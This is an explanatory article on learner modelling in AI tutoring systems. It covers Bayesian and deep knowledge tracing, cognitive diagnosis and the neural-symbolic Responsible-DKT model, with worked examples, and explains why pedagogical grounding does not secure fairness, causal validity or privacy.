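# Fairness, Privacy and Ethical Constraints in AI Tutoring and Learner Modelling: The Technical Measures and How They Differ from Pedagogical Grounding

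## What is a learner model, and what does it decide about a student?

A learner model is the part of a computer tutoring system that estimates what a student knows and revises the estimate as the student works. The system uses the estimate to choose what to teach next. Work on tutoring systems began in the late 1960s, and they now cover subjects from school algebra to programming. Because most of the students are children, researchers want more from a learner model than accurate predictions. Some want its estimates to follow stated knowledge about teaching and learning, a property called pedagogical grounding. Others want the estimates to be equally good for different groups of students, or want to protect the records developers use to train the model. Each requirement has its own techniques, and a model can meet one requirement but fail another.

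### The tutoring loop

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes tutoring as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, such as an algebra problem, and the inner loop runs once per step, such as a line of the student's working. When the student enters a line, the system checks it, may show feedback or a hint, and works out which skills the line gives evidence about. A skill here, often called a "knowledge component" in papers, is one unit of knowledge, such as adding fractions. The learner model then revises its estimates for those skills, and at the end of the task the outer loop uses the new estimates to pick the next task.

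How much the estimate affects a student depends on the system's outer loop. An error in the learner model does little harm in systems that let the student choose tasks from a menu or that follow a fixed sequence. It matters more under mastery learning, where the system keeps assigning tasks from a unit until the student's estimated mastery is high enough to open the next one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high-school classes, kept an estimate for every skill and matched problems to the student's profile. For example, it could pick a problem that needed many skills the student already had and two that were new. Some systems also use the estimate to time feedback, giving it immediately to a beginner and later to a student close to mastery.

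The student bears the consequences of a learner model's errors. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* that learners are typically minors and that the outputs of these systems can affect the course of their education. An estimate that is too low takes up the student's time and may try their patience, because the system assigns more practice on something they can already do. But the answers from that extra practice tend to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too high is harder to correct, because practice on the skill stops and the system collects few further answers that could expose the mistake. Meanwhile, the student moves on to work that requires the missing skill. A teacher may notice, but one who relies on the system's progress report starts from the same wrong estimate.

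### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing estimates a student's changing knowledge from a sequence of right and wrong answers. In *Knowledge tracing*, Corbett and Anderson (1994) introduced the version that later researchers named Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). According to *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026), BKT remains one of the most widely used methods in research and in working tutors.

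BKT treats a skill as something the student either has learned or has not. Nobody can observe this directly. Answers are evidence about it, but noisy evidence, because a student without the skill may guess right and a student with it may slip. Four numbers describe each skill:

- the prior, L: the probability that the student has the skill before the first exercise;
- the learning rate, t: the probability that a student without the skill acquires it at one practice opportunity;
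- the guess rate, g: the probability of a right answer without the skill;
- the slip rate, s: the probability of a wrong answer despite having it.

After each answer the model applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If L is the current estimate of mastery, the revised estimate L′ is:

after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

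after a wrong answer, L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

A second step allows for learning during the exercise itself:

next L = L′ + (1 − L′)t

With a prior of 0.5, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, 50 of 100 students would have the skill, and 45 of them would answer correctly. Another 10 would guess correctly without having the skill. So 45 of the 55 right answers come from students who have the skill, and a right answer raises estimated mastery from 0.5 to 45/55, or 0.82. The wrong answers come from 5 students who slipped and 40 who lacked the skill, so a wrong answer lowers estimated mastery to 5/45, or 0.11. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second step raises these estimates to 0.84 and 0.20.

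The same numbers can be used to calculate the probability that a student's next answer is correct. A student can answer correctly by having the skill and not slipping, or by lacking it and guessing correctly, so the probability is L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g. This is 0.79 for the first student and 0.34 for the second.

Now suppose the system ends practice once mastery passes 0.95. A second right answer takes the first student to 0.96, ending practice after two exercises. The student who began with a wrong answer needs three right ones in a row, so one early mistake doubles the practice to four exercises. Raising the model's assumed guess rate from 0.2 to 0.4 has just as large an effect, because a student with a perfect record would then need four right answers instead of two.

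Developers obtain these settings by fitting the model to logs of past students. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), who present the fitting library *pyBKT*, report a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26 for a unit on polynomial factors in ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. The standard model applies the same values to every student who opens the unit, although many extensions let them vary by student or by question. Pradhan and colleagues point out that several sets of values may explain the same logs equally well, and that most software returns just one set with no indication of how uncertain it is. Their package estimates a range of plausible values instead. As the example with the two guess rates shows, a different set can change when a student may stop.

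The learning step raises the estimate after every exercise, whatever the answer. With the settings above, a student estimated at 0.05 who then answers wrongly ends up at 0.11. The increase comes from the assumption that practice teaches, since the student has given no evidence of learning. Standard BKT also assumes that students never forget a skill once they have learned it. Many later versions relax this assumption with a fifth parameter, the forgetting rate, which matters when comparing BKT with newer methods.

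### Scoring the predictions

Mastery can't be observed directly, so researchers usually judge a learner model by how well it predicts a student's next answer. The common score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of right answers the model correctly predicts against the share of wrong answers it mistakenly predicts will be right, at every cut-off. AUC equals the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

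Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three answers that were right, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two that were wrong. Matching each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The model gave the right answer the higher probability in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC measures only ranking. Halving every probability in the example would leave the score at 0.83, but a system that compares those probabilities with a fixed threshold would behave quite differently. AUC also evaluates predictions of students' answers, whereas the tutor acts on estimates of mastery. Most published scores come from old logs, and *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) found comparatively little work on the live problem of judging mastery from a handful of answers and deciding when to stop assigning problems. A high AUC is therefore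 a reason to take a model seriously, but it does not establish that the model's teaching decisions are good.

### Deep knowledge tracing and its variants

BKT models each skill separately, so progress in one skill doesn't change its estimate of another. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced BKT's few readable parameters with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one step of a sequence to the next. In deep knowledge tracing (DKT), each input encodes which exercise the student attempted and whether the answer was right. The network combines this input with its previous summary, a list of 200 numbers in the paper's experiments, to form a new one. It then uses the new summary to compute the student's probability of success on each exercise in the collection. All exercises share the same summary, so an answer about slopes can change the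 prediction for graphing.

A system can choose the next task by testing each candidate exercise on the trained network and comparing the predicted results. Piech and colleagues did this for a student who had finished 50 exercises on Khan Academy, an online learning site. They calculated that the best next problem was finding the y-intercept of a line, which the student had worked on before.

However, none of the 200 numbers in the summary stands for a particular skill, such as adding fractions. According to *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019), DKT predicts performance on particular problems but doesn't estimate the underlying knowledge. The paper therefore constructs an estimate by averaging a student's predicted success over all the items the student had answered in a skill. The average is usable, but it substitutes predicted performance for mastery, which BKT represents separately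 from the chance of a right answer.

Later networks changed how a model stores or looks up a student's past:

- **DKVMN** (dynamic key-value memory network) splits the summary into slots. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing*, gave it one fixed table that represents concepts and one changing table that holds the student's state on each. An exercise draws mainly on the slots it matches, and the answer mainly alters those. The network can find the concepts itself, so a slot need not correspond to a skill a teacher would recognise.
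- **SAKT** (self-attentive knowledge tracing) drops the running summary. Pandey and Karypis, in *A Self-Attentive model for Knowledge Tracing* (2019), had the network look back over the student's past exercises and give more weight to the relevant ones, a technique called attention.
- **AKT** (attentive knowledge tracing) adds a form of forgetting. Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan (2020), in *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing*, made the weight of a past exercise shrink exponentially with distance, and they adjusted the distance for content. If a student did one exercise on prime numbers, then eight on Venn diagrams, and now meets prime numbers again, the first exercise still counts as fairly close.

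Some more recent networks also have explicit teaching rules built into the computation.

DKT's predictive advantage over BKT is less clear than the first results suggested. Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT on ASSISTments data, against 0.67 for standard BKT. Zhang and colleagues, using a version of that dataset with about 326,000 answers instead of 526,000, reported 0.81 for DKT and 0.63 for BKT. Both comparisons used BKT without forgetting. Badrinath and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Khajah and others in which enabling the forgetting parameter alone brought BKT level with DKT on several datasets.

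Among the neural models the gaps are mostly small. The benchmark *pyKT* (2022) put them through the same tests, including data from a university statics course, from ASSISTments in 2015 and from a programming site called POJ:

| Model | Statics course | ASSISTments 2015 | POJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.822 | 0.727 | 0.609 |
| DKVMN | 0.809 | 0.723 | 0.606 |
| SAKT | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.610 |
| AKT | 0.831 | 0.728 | 0.628 |

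Scores vary far more with the dataset than with the model. SAKT comes last on two of the three datasets, and Ghosh and colleagues also found that it did not beat DKT or DKVMN. They suspected that a student's next answer depends mostly on recent work, so considering older work adds little.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison, ranks the models in yet another order. Lee and colleagues trained models on samples from five school years of one learning platform and tested them on the same year and on later ones. On same-year data, a SAKT model that took individual exercises as input scored about 0.92, BKT with forgetting 0.84 and DKT only 0.74. Four years on, SAKT had lost about 0.17 and BKT about 0.03, so BKT, the oldest method, scored higher than SAKT. The SAKT model had 12.4 million adjustable parameters and BKT had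 2,012. Size alone does not explain the decline, because DKT, with 734,026 parameters, lost less than a smaller SAKT model. Lee and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, which may pick up long-range patterns that vanish when a curriculum changes. On this evidence, BKT looks like a reasonable choice for a school that cannot retrain its tutor every year or two, and it is also easier to interpret.

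### Cognitive diagnosis

Knowledge tracing tracks a student's knowledge over time. Cognitive diagnosis profiles a student across many skills at one point in time, usually assuming that the student's ability stays stable across the answers being analysed. It is like marking a test in which each question counts towards particular skills.

The method needs a table, the Q-matrix, in which experts record which skills each exercise requires. One classical model, DINA, is similar to BKT but does not model change over time. In DINA, a student who has all the required skills answers correctly unless they slip, and a student who lacks any of them can only guess. *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) replaced such hand-written formulas with a neural network but kept the student's profile readable. The profile is a list of numbers between 0 and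 1, one per skill, so 0.9 and 0.2 mean a strong grasp of the first skill and a weak grasp of the second. Such a list is called a knowledge-state vector, whatever model produces it.

To keep the numbers meaningful, Wang and colleagues required that higher proficiency in a skill never lower the predicted chance of a right answer. They enforced this by allowing only positive weights in the layers that turn proficiency into a prediction. DKT has no such guarantee, and its predictions sometimes fall after a right answer. A trained DKT network also computes its summary of a student afresh from whatever answers it receives, while this kind of cognitive diagnosis stores each student's profile as a row of trained parameters inside the model.

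### Chatbot tutors and the idea of responsible AI

A chatbot built on a large language model, a network trained to produce text, can explain fractions and respond to a student's mistake without any of these estimates. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, observe that such a model, used alone, does not build or maintain an explicit representation of what the student knows. It may receive the whole conversation as input, but it stores no estimate of how well the student adds fractions that a teacher could inspect or a system could compare with a mastery threshold. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, recommend combining the two, so that the chatbot handles the conversation and a separate learner model keeps the estimates.

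Both papers present the learner model as a condition of responsible AI in education. Lists of what responsible AI requires vary by author, but they usually include fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and human agency, meaning that people keep control over decisions. Both papers use the definition from Goellner and colleagues (2024), who describe responsible AI as a human-centred approach that aims for user trust through "ethical and reliable decision-making, explainable outcomes, and privacy-preserving implementation".

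## How is teaching knowledge built into a learner model?

Developers can put teaching knowledge into a learner model's equations, into the score it is trained to improve, or into the connections of a neural network. An equation can rule out an implausible update for every student, while a penalty in the training score or a weighted rule only makes such an update less likely.

### BKT's fixed structure

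BKT's designers settled its teaching assumptions before they saw any data, and fitting the model to student logs only sets the four numbers.

Because the model's structure is fixed, some of its behaviour can be proved. The update formula for a right answer gives L′ > L whenever 1 − s > g, so a right answer raises the estimate as long as students with the skill are more likely to answer correctly than students without it. A badly fitted model can violate this condition. With a slip rate of 0.6 and a guess rate of 0.5, a right answer would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.44. Developers can prevent this by capping the two rates.

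The drawback is a crude picture of learning, in which a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and skills have no links to one another. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, considered this drawback acceptable because simpler models can predict as well as deep networks and explain more.

Later work on DKT gave their argument some support. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, found that DKT tends to learn a student's general ability instead of following each skill over time, and that an untrained recurrent network gave similar results to a trained DKT model. A tutor that must choose between teaching fractions and decimals needs more than a measure of general ability, even if that measure predicts answers well.

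### Penalties for inconsistent predictions

A developer can keep DKT but change its training objective. Yeung and Yeung (2018) did this in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* to address two faults in DKT's output. The predicted chance of success on a skill sometimes rose after a wrong answer on that skill, or fell after a right one. Predictions also swung sharply from one answer to the next, even for skills the student was not practising.

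They traced the first fault to the loss, the error score that training reduces. DKT's loss counts only the prediction for the next answer. Suppose many students fail an exercise on ordering decimals and then fail one on ordering fractions. The network can reduce its loss by learning that the first failure predicts the second. The loss does not require the network to lower its estimate for decimals.

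Their version, DKT+, adds three penalties:

new loss = original loss + λᵣr + λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂²

The term r measures how badly the updated prediction fits the answer the student just gave. The term w₁ is the average absolute change in the predictions from one step to the next, across all skills, and w₂² is the average squared change, which gives large jumps more weight. Each of the three λ values sets the strength of one penalty.

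Yeung and Yeung also scored the direction of updates, taking the share that moved the right way minus the share that moved the wrong way. The table shows the share that moved the right way, calculated from their scores.

| Dataset | AUC, DKT | AUC, DKT+ | Right direction, DKT | Right direction, DKT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.821 | 0.823 | 65% | 72% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 81% | 91% |
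| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.734 | 0.729 | 56% | 65% |
| Statics course | 0.816 | 0.835 | 37% | 74% |

On the statics data, plain DKT's updates went the wrong way more often than the right way, yet its AUC was a respectable 0.816, so someone choosing a model by AUC would not have noticed the problem. The penalties corrected much of this with almost no loss in predictive performance, but on the 2009 data more than a quarter of updates still went the wrong way.

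Smoothing has a drawback, because a model's predictions should change suddenly when a student suddenly understands a topic. Yeung and Yeung acknowledge that a model would ideally change only the predictions that the latest answer bears on, but w₁ and w₂ penalise every change alike. Researchers still use similar penalties. *RegKT* (2026) draws one from item response theory, which relates the chance of a right answer to a student's ability and an exercise's difficulty, and *UNVaMP* regularises how estimated knowledge changes over time.

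### Monotonicity

Neural cognitive diagnosis imposes a stricter condition, monotonicity, meaning that higher proficiency never lowers the predicted chance of a right answer. Wang and colleagues' model first subtracts an exercise's difficulty from the student's proficiency in each skill. In one of their examples, a student with a proficiency of 0.60 in ordering fractions meets an exercise with a difficulty of 0.35, so the difference is 0.25. These differences then pass through layers with positive weights, which preserve the direction of any change.

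*A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) reports that most models in the field adopt this assumption. It is meant to keep the numbers in a learner's profile consistent with their labels. Without it, a network could assign a low "fractions" number to a learner who is strong in fractions and still predict answers accurately.

To test the effect, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of students, checking whether the student the model rated higher on a skill also did better on exercises involving that skill. Agreement dropped markedly when they removed the restriction to positive weights. It also dropped when the network learned which skills each exercise needed, instead of taking them from the experts' Q-matrix.

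A study outside education shows that a prediction score can reveal little of this. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) applied the same idea to questionnaires in which people rank statements about themselves. Removing monotonicity left one of its accuracy scores almost unchanged on three datasets (0.278 against 0.279, 0.368 against 0.369, and 0.359 against 0.357), but the agreement between people's estimated traits and their rankings fell to nearly the level of random estimates.

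*Towards the Identifiability and Explainability for Personalized Learner Modeling* (2023) defines an explainable diagnosis as one that correctly reflects the learner's actual state, and notes that researchers usually rely on monotonicity to satisfy this indirectly. A model can be monotonic and still rate a particular student wrongly. Monotonicity also concerns only the step from proficiency to answer, so it does not limit how an estimate may change over time. Wang and colleagues warn that the positive weights used to enforce it may restrict what the network can represent.

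### Prerequisite graphs

Unlike the methods above, graph-based models represent how one skill depends on another. They store skills as points and the relations between them as links. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an early example, GKT (2019), which passes information from an answer along the links to related skills. A wrong answer on adding fractions can then change the estimate for a skill that builds on it, even if the student hasn't practised that skill yet.

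How much teaching knowledge such a graph holds depends on where its links come from. A curriculum expert can draw them, developers can compute them from answer logs, or the network can learn them. The GKT paper tests the two automatic methods. A link found in logs may show only that students tend to pass or fail two exercises together.

Yeung and Yeung tested whether students need to be able to order decimals before they can order fractions, as DKT's predictions suggested. If so, failing decimals should predict failing fractions much better than the reverse. Among students who failed a decimals exercise and went on to fractions, 82% also failed fractions. Among those who failed fractions and went on to decimals, 80% also failed decimals. Yeung and Yeung concluded that students probably acquire the two skills together. The similar rates would also fit Ding and Larson's finding about general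 ability, since a weak student is likely to fail both.

A developer could also write a prerequisite as an explicit rule. For instance, a student who has not mastered adding fractions should get a lower estimate for equations containing fractions. Hooshyar and colleagues propose such rules as future work, and the rules they tested are simpler.

### Rules that shape a network

A neural-symbolic model combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, tried an older form, in which rules determine how the network's units connect and set their starting weights, which training then adjusts. The task was a one-off prediction rather than knowledge tracing. The model used an assessment that 453 Estonian pupils took in third grade to predict whether they would score above or below average on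 a national mathematics test four years later.

The rules came from a theory of self-regulated learning, which is how pupils manage their own study. One rule made the test result depend on motivation, cognition, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and knowledge gained during the assessment. Other rules linked each of these factors to measurements such as attention or the belief that ability can grow.

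For factual and procedural mathematics, the model's AUC was 0.66, below the 0.70 of both logistic regression and a Bayesian network. It identified 71% of the low performers, the highest share of any method, compared with 66% for an ordinary neural network. The test set held about 104 pupils, fewer than half of them low performers, so that five-point difference amounts to only two or three children. The share also depends on the cut-off, which was 0.5 for every method. With a lower cut-off, the other methods would identify more low performers but also raise more false alarms. The evidence for the rules is stronger on conceptual mathematics, where the model had the highest accuracy, at 69%, and an AUC within a point of the best.

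Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues also value the explanations. The ordinary network relied most heavily on gender, while the rule-based one gave most weight to knowledge gained during the assessment, followed by metacognition and motivation. Training set those weights, but because the rules supplied the categories, the explanation was bound to use the theory's terms.

### Responsible-DKT

This older method needs the same number of inputs for every pupil, so it can't handle answer sequences of varying length. Responsible-DKT, which Hooshyar and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this restriction because the whole model, including its recurrent network, is written as a logic program.

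The program starts from facts. Each answer becomes a few short statements that give the skill, the exercise (a "quiz" in the paper) and the result. For a student whose first answer is a correct one on fractions, they include:

- skill_input(1, fractions)
- correct_input(1, right)
- next(1, 2), which says that step 2 follows step 1

The second ingredient is a template, a set of weighted rules containing variables instead of particular students or steps. Two of them carry the teaching knowledge:

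correct(t, x) ← mastered(x, t)

correct(t, x) ← not_mastered(x, t)

Here t is a step and x is a skill or a quiz. The arrow means that the statement on the right counts as evidence about the one on the left. "Mastered" becomes active after two consecutive right answers on x, and "not mastered" after three wrong ones. Hooshyar and colleagues cite research suggesting that students need about seven practice opportunities to master a typical skill, but they chose lower thresholds because many of their students had short records.

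In the next step, called grounding, the software fills in the variables with a student's own facts. If the student gets two fraction exercises right, the first rule becomes correct(3, fractions) ← mastered(fractions, 3). The software then joins all the completed rules into a computation graph, a network of calculations that ends in the prediction. Every student gets a different graph, but all the graphs share one set of weights, which training adjusts as in any neural network.

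In simplified form, the prediction is:

probability of a right answer = σ(n + aM + bN + cH)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The recurrent network supplies n, the two rules supply M and N when they are active, and H summarises the student's earlier attempts at x. Training sets the weights a, b and c. If n alone would give a probability of 0.60, an active non-mastery rule that contributes −1 lowers the prediction to 0.36, while one that contributes −0.1 lowers it to 0.58.

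The rules therefore influence the network's predictions without determining them. As written, the second rule does not require that three wrong answers lower the prediction, so the network has to learn that effect from the data. A developer who wants a firmer guarantee can fix the weights by hand, an option the paper mentions but did not use in its main tests.

### How well Responsible-DKT performed

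The data came from Opiq, a learning platform widely used in Estonian schools, and covered 21,471 interactions by 167 sixth-graders in September 2021. Opiq recorded scores rather than right and wrong answers, so Hooshyar and colleagues labelled the lowest quarter of scores, those below 37, as wrong and the rest as right. This weakens the link between the rules and the teaching idea behind them, because two scores of 37 are enough to activate the mastery rule.

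They trained on 105 students and tested on 30 others, varying the share of training data used and the maximum length of a student's record. The two baselines were a classic DKT and BaseNS-DKT, which was the same logic program without its rule module. The table gives AUC for four of the twelve conditions.

| Training data and record length | Classic DKT | BaseNS-DKT | Responsible-DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
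| 10%, first 10 answers | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 10%, full record | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 100%, first 10 answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 100%, full record | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Across all twelve, Responsible-DKT scored between 0.80 and 0.90 and classic DKT between 0.73 and 0.80. Given full records, Responsible-DKT did better when trained on a tenth of the data than classic DKT did when trained on all of it. That would matter to a small school system with few records.

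Responsible-DKT looks weaker in the smallest condition when judged by measures other than AUC. With 10% of the data and ten answers per student, it identified only 18% of wrong answers, while classic DKT identified 47% and was also more accurate overall (0.84 against 0.78). The paper's claim that its model did better on these measures in every condition contradicts its own table.

Hooshyar and colleagues also measured how predictions moved over time. Volatility is the average absolute change in the predicted probability between consecutive attempts at the same skill. Inconsistency is the share of changes that go the wrong way, such as a rise after a wrong answer.

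| Measure, across record lengths | Classic DKT | BaseNS-DKT | Responsible-DKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0.44–0.46 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Volatility | 0.12–0.14 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.17–0.18 |

The rules reduced inconsistency, but more than a third of the changes in prediction still went the wrong way. Some of these may be harmless, because the model predicts success on the next quiz, and a prediction may reasonably fall after a right answer if the next quiz on the same skill is harder. The paper also describes the measure in two ways, once using the answer before the change and once using the answer after it. Under the second description, a model could score well by predicting the next answer accurately.

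Responsible-DKT's predictions also fluctuated more than those of either baseline. Hooshyar and colleagues interpret this as a decisive response to repeated successes or failures. That is plausible, since a useful model has to change its predictions, but they did not check whether the large jumps occurred when a rule became active. Their plot of one student's predictions can't show this either, because for that illustration they fixed the rule weights and made the rules respond to a single answer.

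In the last third of a record, the model made slightly more errors than classic DKT at two lengths, 18.5% against 16.0% for records of ten answers and 12.0% against 10.5% for records of fifty. The ten-answer percentages are consistent with 15 errors against 13 among 81 predictions, a difference of only two. By the same arithmetic, the model made 36 errors on the whole ten-answer test and classic DKT made 43, so its overall advantage at that length also rests on few answers. The paper gives no margins of error.

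### Did the teaching rules cause the gain?

The comparison with BaseNS-DKT was meant to isolate the effect of the teaching rules, but Responsible-DKT also had H, the summary of earlier attempts. The paper calls this component avg_embed. It averages the stored representations of the student's past attempts at the same skill or quiz, including whether each answer was right:

avg_embed(t, x) = average of the representations at all steps i before t where the student attempted x

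This gives the network direct access to the most relevant part of a student's record, which a recurrent network would otherwise have to carry forward in its running summary. The feature is statistically useful, but it contains no claim about when a student has mastered something. Performance factors analysis, an older, much simpler method, also predicts answers from a student's earlier successes and failures on a skill.

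BaseNS-DKT apparently lacked avg_embed. Hooshyar and colleagues list it among the symbolic rules and say that the baseline excludes the rule module, so only the neural components make predictions. They do not explicitly say that they removed avg_embed, and no experiment tests it separately.

It was also the most active of the three. Its output had an average magnitude of 1.99, compared with 1.67 for the mastery rule and 1.86 for the non-mastery rule. It appeared 284 times in the analysed graphs, compared with 219 times for the mastery rule and 49 for the non-mastery rule. According to the paper, the model relies mainly on these summaries of past attempts.

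The rise in AUC from 0.78 to 0.89 could therefore come largely from better access to past answers. The teaching rules may also have helped, particularly with inconsistency, since they respond directly to runs of right or wrong answers. Training one version with only avg_embed and another with only the two rules would separate the effects. Without that comparison, the results support the combined changes but do not show that teaching knowledge improves prediction.

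Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and did not compare their model with attention-based or graph-based ones. They also left out DKT+, which uses three penalty terms to address the same inconsistency, and BKT, which is interpretable by design and needs little data.

The computation graph makes some of the model's reasoning visible. For one student working on fractions, it showed that the most recent answer had the least influence on the next prediction, which a teacher might well question. But the recurrent part still works with lists of 16 numbers that have no individual meaning, and the researchers did not ask teachers whether they could follow the explanations. The paper describes the model as a partial contribution to responsible AI, with rules that cover teaching but not fairness or privacy.

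### How often researchers test these properties

The evaluation of Responsible-DKT has gaps, but it goes further than most. *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)*, by Krivich, Hooshyar and colleagues (2025), covers 84 studies of deep knowledge tracing models. Of these, 76 reported AUC, but only three quantified how stable predictions were over time. Another 62 showed plots for a few example students, which can illustrate a model's behaviour but give little idea of how often it goes wrong.

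Similarly, 74 of the 84 studies did not address interpretability. Eight tried to explain predictions after the fact, for instance by showing which past answers received the most weight. One plotted the network's internal representations, and another built interpretability into the model's design. Graph-based models were the largest group, at 22 studies, so researchers often represent relations between skills without explaining how those relations affect the estimate for a particular student.

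The review shares several authors with Responsible-DKT, and its criteria favour the qualities that model was designed to have. The faults are not in dispute, however. *Hybrid Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Zanellati, Di Mitri and colleagues, 2024), a review by a separate group, also names sudden spikes and falls in predictions and neglected relations between skills.

Even if stability were measured more often, a school could not use those measurements alone to decide which model to trust. Krivich and colleagues found no established threshold for acceptable stability, and Yeung and Yeung could not say how low their own measures should be, because skills depend on one another differently in each dataset.

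## Why does pedagogical grounding not secure fairness, causal validity or privacy?

A learner model can follow its teaching rules faithfully and still serve one group of students badly or reveal a student's answers. Hooshyar and colleagues acknowledge that the rules in Responsible-DKT do not directly implement ethical principles, fairness constraints or privacy mechanisms. They leave these, and causal relationships, to future work.

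### Four different questions

The four requirements ask about different things, and a researcher needs different evidence to check each one.

| Requirement | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical grounding | Does one student's estimate respond sensibly to that student's answers? | The answers, and the estimate after each one |
| Fairness | Does the model work as well for one group of students as for another? | Results for each group, and so a record of who belongs to which |
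| Causal validity | What would happen if the teaching, or the question, were different? | An experiment, or stated assumptions about what causes what |
| Privacy | What can other people learn about a student from what the system releases? | A list of what it releases, and a view of what those people already know |

The evaluation of Responsible-DKT covered the first row. The model received no information about which groups students belonged to, but leaving gender or poverty status out of the inputs does not prevent a model from treating groups unequally.

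### An unfair model that always moves the right way

The earlier BKT example used a prior of 0.5, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1 for everyone. Suppose the questions are hard to read, so that weaker readers who have the skill slip at a rate of 0.3. Among 100 weaker readers, 50 have the skill and 15 of those answer wrongly. Of the 50 without the skill, 40 answer wrongly. So 15 of the 55 wrong answers come from students who have the skill, and the correct probability that a weaker reader has the skill after a wrong answer is 15/55, or 0.27. The model's estimate is still 0.11, because a slip rate of 0.1 implies only 5 wrong answers from students who have the skill.

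After a right answer, the model slightly overestimates mastery, at 0.82 instead of 0.78. This only partly offsets the underestimate after a wrong answer, so the average estimate for all 100 weaker readers is 0.43, although half of them have the skill. For the other students, the average is correct at 0.50.

For both groups, every right answer raises the model's estimate of a student's knowledge and every wrong answer lowers it. The model would therefore pass a test that checks only whether estimates move in the right direction, yet it underestimates the weaker readers' knowledge. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a mastery threshold of 0.95, practice ends after two right answers in a row. Among students who already have the skill, 81% of the stronger readers would finish after two exercises, but only 49% of the weaker readers would.

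Reading ability is a concern in mathematics software. Stinar, Lee and colleagues examined it in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, using two years of data from 8,549 students. The software's Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) model did not distinguish students by reading level. On average, it predicted answers equally accurately for "emerging" and other readers, but an average over many skills can conceal differences on particular ones. A BKT model can also overestimate students' mastery. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) describe earlier work in which a model fitted to a whole population could pass a significant share of students who had not mastered the material.

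A developer who suspects such a problem needs to know which group each learner belongs to. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) notes that adjusting predictions for each group remains an open problem when that information is missing.

The example also shows that fairness and causal validity are different. Suppose the developer finds the problem and sets the slip rate to 0.3 for weaker readers. The estimates are now correct, but these students need three right answers in a row to finish instead of two, because a right answer to a confusing question is weaker evidence of mastery. Rewording the questions might help them more. The model cannot predict this, because a slip rate of 0.3 looks the same in the logs whether it comes from the wording, an awkward keypad or haste. The developer would have to try the new wording on some students and compare their results with those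 of students who saw the old wording.

Privacy is a separate matter again. With the original settings, BKT can produce only four estimates after two exercises:

- 0.96 after two right answers
- 0.58 after a wrong answer and then a right one
- 0.45 after a right answer and then a wrong one
- 0.13 after two wrong answers

In the BKT example, anyone who knows the settings can work out both answers, in order, from a single number on a progress report, because that estimate responds to the answers. A trained model can also leak information about the students whose records went into it. Neither problem shows up when a researcher checks whether the updates make pedagogical sense.

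Fairness and privacy do not secure pedagogical grounding either. A system could give every student an estimate of 0.5 on every skill, whatever they answer. It would treat all groups alike and reveal nothing about anyone, but it would be useless for teaching because the tutor could not tell who needs more practice. Even its fairness depends on the definition. If 70% of one group and 30% of another have the skill, an estimate of 0.5 is too low on average for the first group and too high for the second.

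### The case for indirect benefits

None of this rules out that grounding helps with the other requirements indirectly. Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025), in *Towards responsible AI for education*, make the fullest case that it does. They identify nine problems with current AI in education:

1. People use "AI" vaguely, often to mean only large language models.
2. Learner models neglect motivation, emotion and metacognition.
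3. Developers make little use of teaching knowledge and rarely involve teachers.
4. Many models ignore the order of events, even when the data record a sequence.
5. Researchers judge sequential models by scores, such as AUC, that ignore that order.
6. Researchers use unreliable methods to explain opaque models.
7. Developers overlook ethical guidelines when they deal with flawed training data.
8. Researchers draw conclusions about what predicts learning without comparing methods.
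9. Systems offer general advice where a student needs individual advice.

Only the seventh item on the paper's list is mainly about bias, and none is about privacy. The paper still proposes neural-symbolic models as a response to the whole list, and several of its arguments are relevant to fairness and privacy.

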